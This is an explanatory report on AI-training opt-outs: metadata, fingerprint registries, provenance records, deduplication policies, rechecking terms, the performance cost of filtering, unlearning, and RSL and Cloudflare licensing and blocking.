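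Social networks have done the same for years. *IPTC releases study about metadata stripping*, a press release published by Wetpixel, reports that in 2016 IPTC found some of the most popular networks removing copyright and identification data from uploaded photos, and that some had become worse since its 2013 test. *The FBMD Identifier in Facebook Photos* (2026) recounts that Facebook deleted most of the existing metadata and wrote its own identifier, beginning with `FBMD`, into the "Special Instructions" field. The identifier stayed the same when someone downloaded the photo and uploaded it again, so Facebook can evidently preserve a metadata field when it has a use for it. The browser company Brave still found the identifier in a July 2026 test.

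Resizing is another common cause of metadata loss. Robertson (2026), in *What happened to the WordPress Photo Directory GPS question?*, checked a photograph of a train station in Porto that the directory offers in four sizes. Only the original still contained its GPS location. A site has good reason to remove a location, which may reveal where the photographer lives. It could do so and keep the rights fields, but many programs offer to remove all metadata at once because that also makes the file smaller.

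A developer should therefore treat an empty field as no information. A value of "prohibited" is much better evidence, because somebody had to enter it and no program has since removed it.

### Recognising a copy by its content

If a copy has lost its metadata, a developer can still compute a code from the copy and look it up in a registry. The simplest code is an exact hash, such as SHA-256. Identical files always produce the same hash, and different files practically never do. But saving an image at slightly lower quality changes the hash completely, so exact hashes find only unaltered copies.

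A perceptual fingerprint changes little when the picture changes little. For a very small version, divide the photograph of the harbour fire into two rows of four squares and write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for the rest. The sky is bright except where the smoke is, and the water is dark, which gives `1101 0000`. Suppose the program treats two pictures as copies if at most one bit differs:

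| Picture | Fingerprint | Bits that differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fire, in a smaller file | `1101 0000` | 0 | match, correctly |
| A lighthouse under a dark cloud, by someone else | `1100 0000` | 1 | false match |
| The fire, mirrored left to right | `1011 0000` | 2 | missed match |

Allowing fingerprints to differ by up to two bits would catch the mirrored copy. But it would also raise the number of matching fingerprints from 9 to 37 of the 256 possible, so more lighthouse images would match.

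Real fingerprints are longer, but comparing a large registry with a large corpus can still produce many false matches. If 64-bit fingerprints were random, comparing a registry of 6.5 million pictures with the 12.8 billion images of CommonPool would wrongly match about 37,000 of the images if the program allowed 5 different bits, and about 800 million if it allowed 10. A longer fingerprint makes such accidental matches far rarer, but it doesn't help with pictures that look alike, such as two photographers' shots of the same goal.

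The Commission's study on an opt-out registry chose the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post that argues for the technology, lists the ISCC's layers. The table shows how converting a JPEG picture to PNG affects each layer.

| Layer | Computed from | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | title and description, if available | the same if the title survives |
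| Semantic-Code | the meaning of the content | nearly the same |
| Content-Code | the visible picture | nearly the same |
| Data-Code | the bytes of the file | different |
| Instance-Code | an exact hash of the file | different |

A developer can use the Instance-Code to confirm that a file is an identical copy and the Content-Code to find altered copies. Rights holders can compute the code on their own computers without uploading the work. They can also do this years after publication, whereas metadata can't be embedded in copies already in circulation.

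Bitkom calls ISCC outdated and "collision-prone", meaning that different works too often get matching codes, and adds that nobody has defined how similar two codes must be to count as a match. The Wolters Kluwer post calls ISCC robust to compression, cropping and minor edits. Neither gives an error rate. Bitkom's point about the threshold is the stronger one, because the number of false matches depends heavily on it. A developer can't tell whether it has complied with a registry until someone sets the threshold.

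### Why plain text is the hard case

A photograph has clear boundaries and a file that can hold licence terms as metadata, but a news story has neither once its text leaves the page. When a reader copies three paragraphs into a forum, no metadata is copied with them. Some companies mark text with invisible characters, but a cleaning program can delete these without changing the visible text.

Fingerprints are hard to match for text because developers rarely extract exactly the words the publisher wrote. ISCC computes a text's Content-Code by ignoring spaces, punctuation and capitals, collecting all overlapping runs of 13 characters, and condensing them into a code, usually of 64 bits. Suppose the agency registers a wire report of 2,000 characters, and a developer's program extracts it from a client's site along with 2,000 characters of menus and headlines. The two versions share about half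 their runs, so about 16 of the 64 bits will differ, compared with about 32 for two unrelated texts.

A program that allows up to 10 bits to differ will miss the report. If it allows 16, an unrelated text will match about 250 of the registry's 6.5 million entries by chance. A 256-bit code would remove nearly all of these chance matches, but the program would still have to accept texts that are only half alike. It would therefore also match articles from two newspapers that print the same long statement from a minister, each with its own reporting around it.

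Other changes defeat the method altogether. A translation or a thorough rewrite shares almost no runs with the original. Metales and colleagues found this for articles that language models had reworded. A story that an editor updates six times on the day of the storm needs six registrations. Books are easier because they are long, change rarely and circulate as whole files.

Syndication can also leave the registry with two owners for one code, if both the agency and news.example register the budget report. The fingerprint correctly matches the two texts, but only the contract between the two companies shows whose terms apply.

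### Spawning's registry and the risk of a single operator

The start-up Spawning ran the best-known opt-out registry, Do Not Train, where artists could list images they wanted kept out of AI training. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, agreed to honour its entries. The registry ended in 2025.

Bitkom complains about the registry's downtime, slow lookups and lack of any check on who was registering what. It also objects that artists had to find their images by hand, one address or picture at a time. Some of these problems came down to money and engineering, but the dependence on one company, Spawning, was more basic. When Spawning stops answering queries, a program that checks the registry gets no result, and a careless developer may treat that as "no objection". Artists then have to enter their refusals again somewhere else. An artist who later sues over a copy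 made in 2024 also needs proof that the refusal was in the registry at the time, and the best record of that belonged to Spawning.

CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot that ran for 18 months until September 2026, shows one way around this. It was a registry of works in the public domain or under open licences. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, reports that every entry had a cryptographic signature identifying who declared it, and that users could keep a full, up-to-date copy of the registry. A copy with 6.5 million records ran on a Mac mini. A developer with its own copy doesn't need to send a query for each file, which addresses the complaint about slow lookups, and the entries would survive if the operator closed.

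Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, conclude from the pilot that such registries work at scale. They want many of them, each run by people who know the works, with the EUIPO setting standards, certifying registries and providing one combined view. Both have a stake in this, since Keller's organisation led the pilot and Posth's company, Liccium, builds registry software. The pilot was also an easy test of trust, because its five data suppliers were institutions such as the Rijksmuseum, declaring works free to use. An opt-out registry would have to deal with strangers who register other people's work, and with owners who disagree.

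### The Commission's feasibility study

The European Commission awarded a contract for a study of an EU opt-out registry in April 2025 and published the results in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found that existing opt-outs were fragmented and often ineffective, and concluded that a registry with fingerprints would be feasible and would usefully supplement them.

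A rights holder would compute an ISCC, create a record and declare the opt-out. A developer would obtain the content, compute its ISCC and check it against the registry. The study also describes a check by source, in which a developer excludes opted-out websites before crawling. That check uses addresses and has the same limits as robots.txt. It takes fewer resources because the developer never downloads the files, whereas the ISCC check can start only after the developer has made a copy.

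The study weighed one central database against separate registries and recommended a combination. Collecting societies or national bodies would register rights holders and their works, and a central search service at the EUIPO would direct developers' queries to the right records. The news agency could then register its reports through an organisation that already knows it, and developers would have only one place to search. Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the researchers want a pilot before any wider rollout. The Commission announced in September that it was planning one with the EUIPO.

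The registry would store information about works, not copies of them. It would not sell licences or decide who owns a work, although the study discusses ways to handle disputes. ISCC would be used alongside existing identifiers such as ISBNs. Much of the data would have to come from existing databases, and Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* describes rights metadata in Europe as often incomplete, inconsistent or inaccessible. Importing such records in bulk would carry their errors into the registry.

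The feasibility study includes indicative cost scenarios. STM, the academic publishers' association, expects the registry to be expensive to build and maintain but doesn't name a sum (*EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*). The €300,000 in the European Commission's tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), was the estimated price of the study, not the registry. STM also objects that a registry does nothing to make AI companies comply. That is true of every method so far, but it matters more for an expensive one.

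The British government considered a similar "do not train" registry as part of an opt-out plan it has since shelved. Respondents argued that individual creators could not opt out every copy of their work on every platform. A fingerprint registry would reduce that burden, since one entry covers all the copies a program can recognise. A photographer with 40,000 pictures would still need software to register them automatically.

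### Should developers have to check the work itself?

The EU's Code of Practice leaves room for both kinds of terms, since the commitment in Measure 1.3 mentions both location-based and asset-based metadata (reproduced in Open Future, 2026). The dispute over the Commission's planned list of protocols is therefore largely about whether developers must look inside files. Rights holders and developers disagreed strongly about all seven candidate protocols in the consultation, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*.

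CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, argues against an asset-based duty in a commentary on its Disruptive Competition Project site. It says that anyone can alter embedded metadata and that websites routinely strip it when they compress files, so making it last would require a "disruptive overhaul" of the web. Metadata also records the terms only as they stood when it was embedded. If a photographer sells the rights to an agency, old copies keep the photographer's terms while new ones have the agency's, and a developer may find both. CCIA argues that an improved robots.txt would give developers everywhere one standard to follow.

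Picture agencies, by contrast, want terms attached to the image itself. An agency's pictures appear mostly on its customers' websites, where it can't edit robots.txt. CEPIC, which represents the agencies, asked the Commission's AI Office to recognise IPTC metadata as an established and effective way to opt out. IPTC supports asset-based terms without rejecting other kinds, and has worked on TDMRep, C2PA and AIPREF as well as its own metadata property.

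AEPO-ARTIS, which represents performers, thinks both sides overlook its members. A session singer controls neither the streaming site nor the record company's audio file, and so can't edit a path rule or a metadata field. A registry might help if a collecting society could enter recordings on the singer's behalf.

CCIA is right that metadata often disappears, and Metawatch's 9.9% figure makes it hard to call IPTC metadata effective on news sites. That is a reason not to rely on metadata alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring a refusal that is still in the file. The argument about false claims applies to robots.txt too, since a site operator can write rules for works it doesn't own. Preserving a few rights fields is also less disruptive than CCIA suggests, because image software can usually keep them with a change of settings.

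Reading the Data Mining field in a picture they have already downloaded takes developers very little work, and honouring a false refusal loses them one picture. Comparing every file in a corpus with a registry takes far more computing, and a loose matching threshold could remove hundreds of millions of images that nobody reserved. It seems reasonable to require developers to read the field now, and to wait for published error rates before requiring them to check files against a registry.

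### Choosing a method for each kind of content

Fingerprints work well for sound recordings because most copies reproduce the same performance from start to finish. But a fingerprint of the recording won't find a cover version, so it is more useful to a record company than to a songwriter. People often copy whole software files unchanged, so even an exact hash finds many of the copies. Programmers also usually name the licence in a comment at the top of each file. That comment survives conversion to plain text, but most open-source licences have no term about AI training.

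| Content | First choice | Useful addition | Copies it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | path rules and headers on every site that publishes it, with a duty to add them in syndication contracts | RSL terms around each syndicated report; a registry for books | pasted extracts, translations, rewrites |
| Images | IPTC Data Mining property in every file, including resized versions | a header from the image host; a fingerprint registry once one accepts opt-outs | screenshots and stripped copies, until a registry can recognise them |
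| Audio | a fingerprint registry once one accepts opt-outs, and until then terms in the contracts with distributors | tags in the file; a header from the host | cover versions, remixes, short samples |
| Code | a licence file in the project and a licence line in every source file | exact hashes of released files | rewritten code, and files from which a program has removed the comments |

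## Applying the terms when building a training corpus, and after they change

A refusal in a header, a page tag or an image's metadata has no effect if the developer's software discards it before anyone decides what to train on. Most text extraction discards it. A developer that wants to honour the terms has to save them when it fetches a page and keep them attached to the text until training starts. By then the publisher may have changed the terms, and another copy of the same text may have different terms.

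### Save the evidence when fetching

The developer should write a provenance record for each file it fetches, stating where the file came from, when it was fetched, and under what terms. Most of this is hard to reconstruct later.

| What to save | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|
| requested address and final address | a redirect can lead to a path with different rules |
| time of the fetch | it determines which version of the terms applied |
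| name the crawler used | it determines which group in robots.txt applied |
| robots.txt, with its status code and time of download | the site may change it the next day, and "not found" and "server error" have opposite effects |
| all response headers | they may contain an AIPREF preference, a TDMRep value or a link to an RSL licence |
| the page's original HTML | text extraction removes tags and `script` blocks |
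| every RSL file or policy that the page links to | the same link may lead to a different version next month |
| for pictures, the unaltered file and the address of the page that showed it | resizing may remove the metadata, and the file's address rarely leads to the owner |
| a hash of the content | it shows which version of the page the record describes |

The record needs a separate time for robots.txt because a crawler may reuse a saved copy of that file for up to 24 hours. Suppose the crawler downloads the file at 6:00, the publisher adds a refusal at 9:00, and the crawler fetches an article at 15:00. Illyes and Thomson accept that a crawler may miss updates in this period. If the record includes both the 6:00 and 15:00 downloads, the developer can show that it followed the rules in its saved copy.

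An unaltered picture may also contain a watermark, which can help identify the owner but isn't a refusal of training. Lee and colleagues found watermarks in 106 of 955 random images from CommonPool. Software can't reliably replace checking by eye. The best of the four detectors they tested on these images found 59% of the watermarked ones, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark. If the developer crops its pictures and deletes the originals, nobody can recheck the originals with a better detector.

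These records are small compared with the pages. At one kilobyte each, records for all 2.2 billion pages of Common Crawl's latest crawl would fill 2.2 terabytes. The developer needs to store robots.txt only once per host and version. For 41.2 million hosts, at perhaps two kilobytes per file, that adds about 80 gigabytes.

A developer that starts from Common Crawl can take most of the record from the WARC files. Common Crawl also publishes the robots.txt files its crawler received, in separate archive files. The record should give Common Crawl's capture time and list CCBot as the crawler, since the developer's own crawler never visited the site.

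### Evaluate the terms and keep the reasons

A program can now apply the matching rules of each format to the record. It should store a separate result for each format, along with the line that produced it. For a weather report on news.example, the stored result might look like this:

```json
{
  "document": "weather-storm-0301",
  "final_address": "https://news.example/articles/weather/storm",
  "fetched": "2027-03-01T09:14Z",
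  "crawler": "ExampleBot",
  "aipref_training": "allowed",
  "aipref_evidence": "robots.txt copy 88f1, line 6",
  "rsl_training": "permitted, free",
  "rsl_evidence": "rsl.xml copy 27c0, second content element",
  "tdmrep": "unset",
  "parser_version": "2.3"
}
```

If a developer records permission only as "yes" or "no", a "yes" could mean that the publisher allowed training, or that it published no terms and the developer is relying on a copyright exception. If a court narrows that exception, the developer can't identify the material that depended on it.

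Saved evidence also lets the developer reassess which content it may use without crawling again. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may soon decide whether a reservation in ordinary prose counts as machine-readable. If it does, a developer that saved each site's legal page can search those pages for reservations. Without saved pages, the developer has to download the current ones, which may differ from what the site published when it was copied. The parser's version also belongs in the record, because a bug in it may have misread thousands of files.

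### Carry the record into the corpus

Each document needs an identifier, stored in a field separate from the text, that points to its record. If the developer writes the address into the text instead, a cleaning program may delete it.

If an RSL block covers only part of a page, such as an agency report next to a staff comment, the developer should split the page into two documents with separate identifiers before extracting the text. Once the text is extracted, nobody can tell which part the block restricted.

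Later steps create new documents from old ones, such as translations, summaries, or sets of questions and answers. Each new document should list the identifiers of the documents it came from. Otherwise, the developer won't know to remove it when a refusal covers one of its sources. When the developer converts the corpus into tokens and packs them into large files, it should keep an index of where each document is stored. It can then remove an article by rebuilding one file instead of searching the whole corpus.

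Deduplication programs usually delete surplus copies of a document along with their records. A developer should keep those records, and an ID number for each group of matching documents, because the deleted copy may be the one that carried a refusal of AI training.

### Decide between copies with different terms

Suppose three websites publish nearly the same copy of an agency report on the budget. The site daily.example allows training on all its pages. News.example forbids it under `/wire/`, as the agency wishes. A local blog has no terms. The developer keeps one copy per report and is willing to train on text without terms. If the agency supplies 200 reports like this, the number that end up in the training data depends on the developer's policy:

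| Policy | Reports used, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| remove refused copies, then deduplicate | 200 |
| deduplicate at random, then follow the terms of the copy kept | about 133 |
| follow the strictest terms in each group | 0 |
| trace the original and follow its owner's terms | 0, if the developer identifies the agency and its refusal |

In the first two rows, the developer follows the terms of the copy it keeps. The rows differ only in whether it removes refused copies before or after the program picks which copy to keep. If it removes them first, the refusal is lost along with the copy from news.example, and the program picks one of the other two. The developer then trains on all 200 reports, even though it has obeyed every rule it found.

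If the developer follows the terms of the copy it keeps, it needs almost no extra computing and loses almost no text. But most or all of the agency's refusal has no effect, and the agency can't predict which reports will be used. The developer also takes a legal risk, since its own records would show that it saw the refusal and trained on the same words.

Following the strictest terms found on any copy of a text protects the agency fully. Under AIPREF's combining rule, a single "no" is enough when several statements apply to one file, and this approach extends the rule to several copies of one text. The developer loses every text that has even one copy whose terms prohibit the use. Only texts with copies are at risk, but they made up nearly a fifth of the news articles in Metales and colleagues' sample.

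The strictest policy can also harm a licensor that wants to allow training. Suppose a reader reposts the harbour story from `/articles/` on a site whose hosting company refuses training by default. News.example has sold the developer a licence for the story, but the program excludes it because the hosting company, which owns nothing in the story, refuses training. The problem is worse if the program treats two pages as copies when they share only a cookie notice. It will then apply one site's refusal to the other site's articles, so it should compare the articles without such standard text.

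Tracing the original gives the most accurate result for the licensor. In this case it would also show that daily.example may have had no right to allow training on the report. The developer can look for an agency credit or a canonical tag, or group the copies by the canonical URL in the agency's RSL block. The earliest capture is an unreliable guide to the original because a crawler may have visited the blog before the agency's site. Tracing takes too much human work to do for billions of documents, and it often fails for text without a credit.

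A developer can sensibly follow the strictest terms by default and make an exception for licences from an owner it has verified. It should then train on the copy it received under the licence. Tracing is worth the effort for large groups and valuable sources.

Keller similarly argues that developers should not only leave out the copy of a work that carries an opt-out, but also look for other copies in their data. This is difficult for text, because if news.example closes `/wire/` to crawlers, a developer that complies never fetches the reports and has nothing to compare with the copies on other sites. The agency could supply reference files, but Keller doubts that rights holders trust developers enough to hand them over. It could send fingerprints instead, but these have weaknesses for short texts. Keller also warns that having to find copies could give the richest developers another advantage.

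### Recheck the terms before training

Suppose a developer fetches the storm report on 1 March, when news.example's AIPREF and RSL terms both allow training on its weather reports for free. On 10 March the publisher changes both to refuse training. The developer starts training on 20 April, 50 days after the fetch.

| Rule | Result for the stored copy on 20 April |
|---|---|
| AIPREF, no second fetch | the preference of 1 March applies, so training is allowed |
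| AIPREF, page fetched again on 15 March | the new copy has a refusal; the old one arguably keeps its permission |
| RSL, no period stated | the developer had to recheck by 31 March and would have found the refusal |
| RSL, with a period of 90 days | the developer may rely on the old licence until 30 May |

Under Illyes and Thomson's draft, a crawler applies the robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page. Later changes take effect only after the crawler has downloaded the new robots.txt and then fetched the page again. A developer can therefore know on the day of the fetch which preference it has to follow, but the publisher can't withdraw permission for copies already made.

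The rule also gives a developer that has permission a reason not to visit again. If it returns on 15 March and the report is unchanged, it will have two copies of the same text with opposite preferences, and the strictest policy would exclude both.

The RSL Technical Steering Committee, by contrast, requires clients to recheck. A publisher can use the `max-age` attribute to set how many days a client may rely on a licence without checking for changes, and the default is 30. The client has to check both the licence file and whatever pointed to it, such as the `License` line in robots.txt. If news.example leaves its old `rsl.xml` in place and points the `License` line to a new file, a developer that checks only the old file will miss the change.

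It isn't clear that this duty reaches a copy the developer has already stored. The publisher has several arguments that it does:

- The specification's duties apply to any system that "requests, retrieves, or processes" a covered work, and training processes the stored copy.
- RSL licences are expressly "not permanent grants".
- One of RSL's payment types charges for every use in training, which makes sense only if the terms still matter after the fetch.

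The developer can answer that `max-age` works like an expiry date on a saved web page, which sets when a crawler should download the page again. The specification does not require a client to delete earlier copies or stop using them. It also allows lasting licences, since a licence server can issue a token that never expires and a "purchase" is a one-time payment.

The publisher's reading seems better for a free licence that the developer found on the site. On 20 April the developer can rely only on the published file, which may no longer count as authoritative after 31 March. A developer that bought a licence is in a stronger position because its contract should specify how long the permission lasts, but it should still check whether its token expires.

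The result under copyright law may differ from that under either format. In Keller's view, an opt-out under EU law applies only to copies made after the developer receives it, so the reservation of 10 March doesn't affect the download of 1 March. But training makes further copies, all in April, and the publisher can argue that the reservation covers those. The developer can reply that Article 4 lets it keep a lawful copy for as long as the mining requires, a right that would mean little if it couldn't then mine the copy. The directive doesn't expressly resolve this.

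A developer can avoid the dispute by setting a cut-off date shortly before training and checking the terms again on that day. Keller recommends setting the date as close as possible to the start of training and publishing it with the model. Publishers then know which models a new refusal can still affect.

How long this check takes depends on where the terms are. At 1,000 requests per second, a program could download robots.txt from all 41.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's latest crawl in less than 12 hours. Terms in headers or page tags require a request for every page, and 2.2 billion requests would take 25 days. A developer could reasonably recheck robots.txt and site-wide RSL files for every site, and recheck individual pages only where it relies on a permission it found there.

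The developer should exclude a document if a refusal applied either when the page was fetched or at the cut-off. Checking the terms recorded at the fetch is necessary because the site may have since closed or changed owners, and checking again at the cut-off identifies publishers that have since refused. If a site has gone from refusal to permission, the developer should fetch the page again, because under AIPREF the new permission doesn't apply to the old copy.

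### Applying today's opt-outs to old captures

The largest published example of such a check comes from Switzerland. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two open language models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Most of the text came from Common Crawl captures made between 2013 and 2024, when few sites had rules for AI crawlers.

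The team took the million web domains that contributed the most text to each of two large corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb-2 for other languages, and downloaded every robots.txt file they could still reach in January 2025. If a site blocked any of 11 named AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they removed its content from every year of the data. This shrank the educational part of the English corpus by about 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and the multilingual corpus by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion.

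This goes well beyond AIPREF, which would not have affected any of the old captures. The approach also treats a refusal to one company as a refusal to everyone, so a site that blocked only Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, was removed from the training data of a Swiss research model. That reading is generous to publishers, but a narrower one would have missed many of them. Of the English documents that the team counted as removed, 82% came from sites that blocked GPTBot and only 64% from sites that blocked CCBot, whose captures the team was using.

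The method has gaps too:

- If a robots.txt was unavailable, the team kept the site's text. A newspaper that refused training in 2023 and closed in 2024 would count as willing.
- The filter read only robots.txt, so it missed refusals in headers, page tags, TDMRep files and terms of service.
- It worked by address, so copies on other sites stayed in.
- The models came out in September 2025. Publishers that opted out between January and September were too late.

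Hernández-Cano and colleagues also leave it unclear how much of news.example they would have removed, since its robots.txt closes only `/forum/` to GPTBot. They write in one place that they removed the blocked content and in another that they removed the content of websites that had blocked a crawler. The publisher would lose 100 pages from the corpus under the first description and all 1,000 under the second.

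### What honouring opt-outs costs in performance

Developers often argue that they can't build good models without the sites that refuse. Fan and colleagues tested this using the same list of crawlers. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the data. One model used the unfiltered FineWeb-Edu corpus, and another used the corpus without opted-out sites. For a third, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, to simulate the whole news industry opting out.

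| Training data | Average score on ten general tests |
|---|---|
| unfiltered | 42.5% |
| without opted-out sites | 42.8% |
| without opted-out sites and news publishers | 42.6% |

The filtered model's small lead comes from one test, Winogrande, on which it scored 57.5% against the unfiltered model's 52.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Without that test, the unfiltered model leads by 41.4% to 41.1%, so it is fair to conclude that the experiment found no difference.

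There might still be a difference that such small models can't show. On a common-sense test with five possible answers per question, both scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more and might lose more. The experiment also trained both models on the same number of tokens, so it measured only the effect of a different mixture of sites. A developer that uses every page it can get would also have 8% less text.

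The filtered model did worse on some narrower tests, which covered facts taken from tables and lists, and false statements written to mislead a model. To test individual subjects, Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without refused pages from major sites. Adding back nine medical sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. News and science sites made no consistent difference.

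The amount of text may explain part of the gain from adding the refused medical pages, which contained about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for mathematics and science. In a shorter run, adding the medical pages slightly lowered the score on biomedical research, which also weakens the result.

Fan and colleagues think removing news made so little difference partly because other sites republish it. The experiment therefore measured how honouring opt-outs only by web address affects model performance. Honouring them for every copy of a work would remove more text and could reduce performance more.

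The filter slightly reduced what the models learned from the New York Times. When Fan and colleagues gave the models the openings of 12,800 Times articles, the longest passage the filtered model reproduced was on average 8% shorter than the unfiltered model's. On multiple-choice questions about the articles, the filtered model scored 27.5%, compared with 28.9% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing.

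Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with such a filter, scored close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests. But they had no second 70-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered data, so their results don't measure how much the filter lowered performance. How much it would affect the largest commercial models also remains unknown, especially in medicine.

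### Handle refusals that arrive after training has started

How much a late refusal can achieve depends on when it arrives:

| Stage | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| before the corpus is finished | delete the document and its copies |
| corpus finished, training not started | use the index to rebuild the files that contain them |
| during training | leave them out of the remaining data |
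| after training | leave them out of the next model, and limit what the current one can output |

Removing text during training can be practical because developers often change the data mixture during a run. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained their 70-billion-parameter model in five stages with different mixtures, though they had to modify their training software to support this. A developer with a similar system could drop a publisher's text at the next change of stage, although the model would keep what it had already learned from it.

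After training, the developer cannot delete the harbour story from the model as if it were a file. Each batch of text changed the model's weights a little and later batches changed them again, so no separate part of the model corresponds to the story. The only certain way to remove its influence is to train again without it. For the larger Apertus model, that would mean repeating a run on up to 4,096 graphics processors.

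The cheaper methods are all incomplete. An output filter can stop a chatbot from printing the story, but the model still contains whatever it memorised. Further training can teach a model to refuse such requests, but Hernández-Cano and colleagues cite research in which a little additional training undid this in models including GPT-4, which then reproduced thousands of training examples. A third approach, machine unlearning, adjusts the weights to reduce the effect of chosen texts. The developer has to know exactly which texts to target. A good provenance record solves that problem, but the developer still has to handle each case separately and accept that the model may get worse at other things.

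Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore tried to prevent memorisation in the first place, with a method called Goldfish loss. The training program leaves out about one token in 50 when it corrects the model's predictions, so the model isn't trained to predict those tokens. The program calculates which tokens to skip from the text before them, so it skips the same ones in every copy of a passage, and the model can't learn them from another copy. If the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess at those points and tends to drift away from the original.

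Skipping 2% of a text's tokens during training is meant to keep a model from reciting the text. In one test, models recited very little of the passages from old books that had been inserted into their training data up to 128 times. A differently edited copy could weaken the protection, because a change in the preceding words can make the program skip different tokens. The method also doesn't help a publisher that objects to the training itself, since the model still learns from the other 98% of the text.

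Material is even harder to remove from other people's copies. Lee and colleagues report that users had downloaded CommonPool more than two million times by July 2025. Its curators could delete an address from the dataset, but not from those downloads or from the models trained with them. The same would be true if Common Crawl deleted its captures of news.example, as US publishers have asked it to do for their own sites.

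A publisher that sells a training licence should therefore state what happens when the licence ends. "The developer must stop using the articles" could mean deleting the files, starting no new training runs, or withdrawing every model trained on the articles. A developer can easily do the first two but is unlikely to agree to the third for the price of 600 news articles, so a publisher that wants models withdrawn should say so before handing over the text.

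## Enforcing the terms and checking whether they were kept

A publisher can state its terms and rely on developers to follow them, or set up its server to refuse requests that don't meet them. Robots.txt only states terms. RFC 9309 (Koster et al.) says that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization", and the New York court took a similar view in the Ziff Davis case. A login, a firewall rule or an encrypted file prevents a crawler from getting the text unless it meets the publisher's condition.

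Many sites disallow AI programs in robots.txt but don't block them, or block them without disallowing them there. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compares sites' robots.txt files with how their servers respond to AI crawlers and fetchers. A fetcher is a program that gets a page because a chatbot's user has asked a question. Of the refusals that fetchers met, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt didn't disallow them. Of the sites that did disallow a fetcher, 62% served it the page anyway.

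### Buying an RSL licence for /articles/

The RSL file that news.example publishes sends developers to a web page where they can ask for a price. To sell licences automatically, the publisher would name a licence server in the file:

```xml
<content url="/articles/" server="https://licences.example">
```

A purchase under the RSL Technical Steering Committee's specification then works like this:

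1. ExampleBot finds the `License` line in robots.txt, downloads the RSL file and reads that training on `/articles/` is for sale through licences.example.
2. Its developer registers with the licence server and receives an ID and a secret. The specification doesn't standardise registration or billing, so the developer may have to arrange both separately with each server.
3. ExampleBot sends the server its ID and secret, the licence it wants and the scope. If the server accepts, it returns a licence token, which is a string of characters with a stated lifetime.
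4. ExampleBot requests `/articles/storm` and puts the token in a header, `Authorization: License rsl_7f3k`.
5. News.example's web server checks the token itself or asks the licence server whether it covers this address. If it does, the web server sends the article.

If ExampleBot used the same token for `/wire/budget`, the licence server would answer:

```json
{
  "active": true,
  "permitted": false,
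  "reason": "License does not cover this resource."
}
```

The token is valid, but not for that path, so news.example refuses the request. The publisher can exclude the 120 freelance articles in the same way. A web server that follows the specification explains a refusal with one of four codes:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 401 | the token is missing, invalid or expired |
| 402 | the crawler has no licence yet, or hasn't paid |
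| 403 | the licence forbids the requested use |
| 503 | the licence server doesn't respond |

The web server sends the licence server only the token and the address. The web server can therefore enforce the limit to `/articles/`, but not a limit on use to one model or a ban on chatbot answers, because those depend on what the developer does after the download. The token also doesn't establish who is using it, and the specification recommends combining it with a separate check of the crawler's identity.

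Under Really Simple Licensing (RSL), naming a licence server does not block crawlers unless the publisher's own web server requires tokens, which the specification makes optional. The web server also has to distinguish crawlers from human readers, who have no tokens but should still be able to open pages. RSL has no method for this, so the publisher needs another service to do it.

The publisher could also pack the 480 articles it can license into one encrypted archive that anyone can download. Only a developer with a valid token could get the key from the licence server. Encryption suits bulk files, recordings and e-books better than ordinary web pages, since a reader's browser doesn't request keys. Unlike the other barriers, it still protects the articles if a stranger copies the archive to another site, because the copy is useless without the key. However, a developer that has decrypted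 the archive can copy the text files like any others.

### Cloudflare's barriers and signed crawlers

Cloudflare's network sits between a website and its visitors, so it can block a crawler before the request reaches the site. A customer can block known AI crawlers with one setting. Since December 2024, Cloudflare has also offered a tool that turns lines in robots.txt into firewall rules, so `Disallow: /wire/` would block every crawler that Cloudflare recognises from that path.

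In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing pay-per-crawl, which lets a site allow, block or charge each crawler. When a crawler requests a page it must pay for, Cloudflare returns HTTP code 402 and a price. The crawler can repeat the request and accept the price, or state in advance the most it will pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site.

| | RSL licence token | Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, as launched |
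|---|---|---|
| What the developer buys | a licence with stated terms | delivery of a page |
| Scope | any path | one price for the whole site |
| Permitted uses | named in the licence | left to the site's other terms |
| Payment | once, by subscription, or per crawl, training use or output | per page delivered |
| Who checks | the site's server, with the licence server's help | Cloudflare |

If news.example set a single price for the whole site, it would have to block the other three sections separately to avoid selling access to the agency's reports. A publisher can combine the two systems by describing its terms in an RSL file and leaving payment and blocking to a company such as Cloudflare.

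Both systems depend on knowing which crawler is making a request. A crawler normally gives its name in a header, but any program can send any name. Web Bot Auth, a method that Cloudflare supports and an IETF group is standardising, identifies the crawler by a signature instead. The crawler's operator publishes a public key and keeps the matching secret key, without which nobody can produce a valid signature. The crawler signs each request, including the name of the site and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature against the public key.

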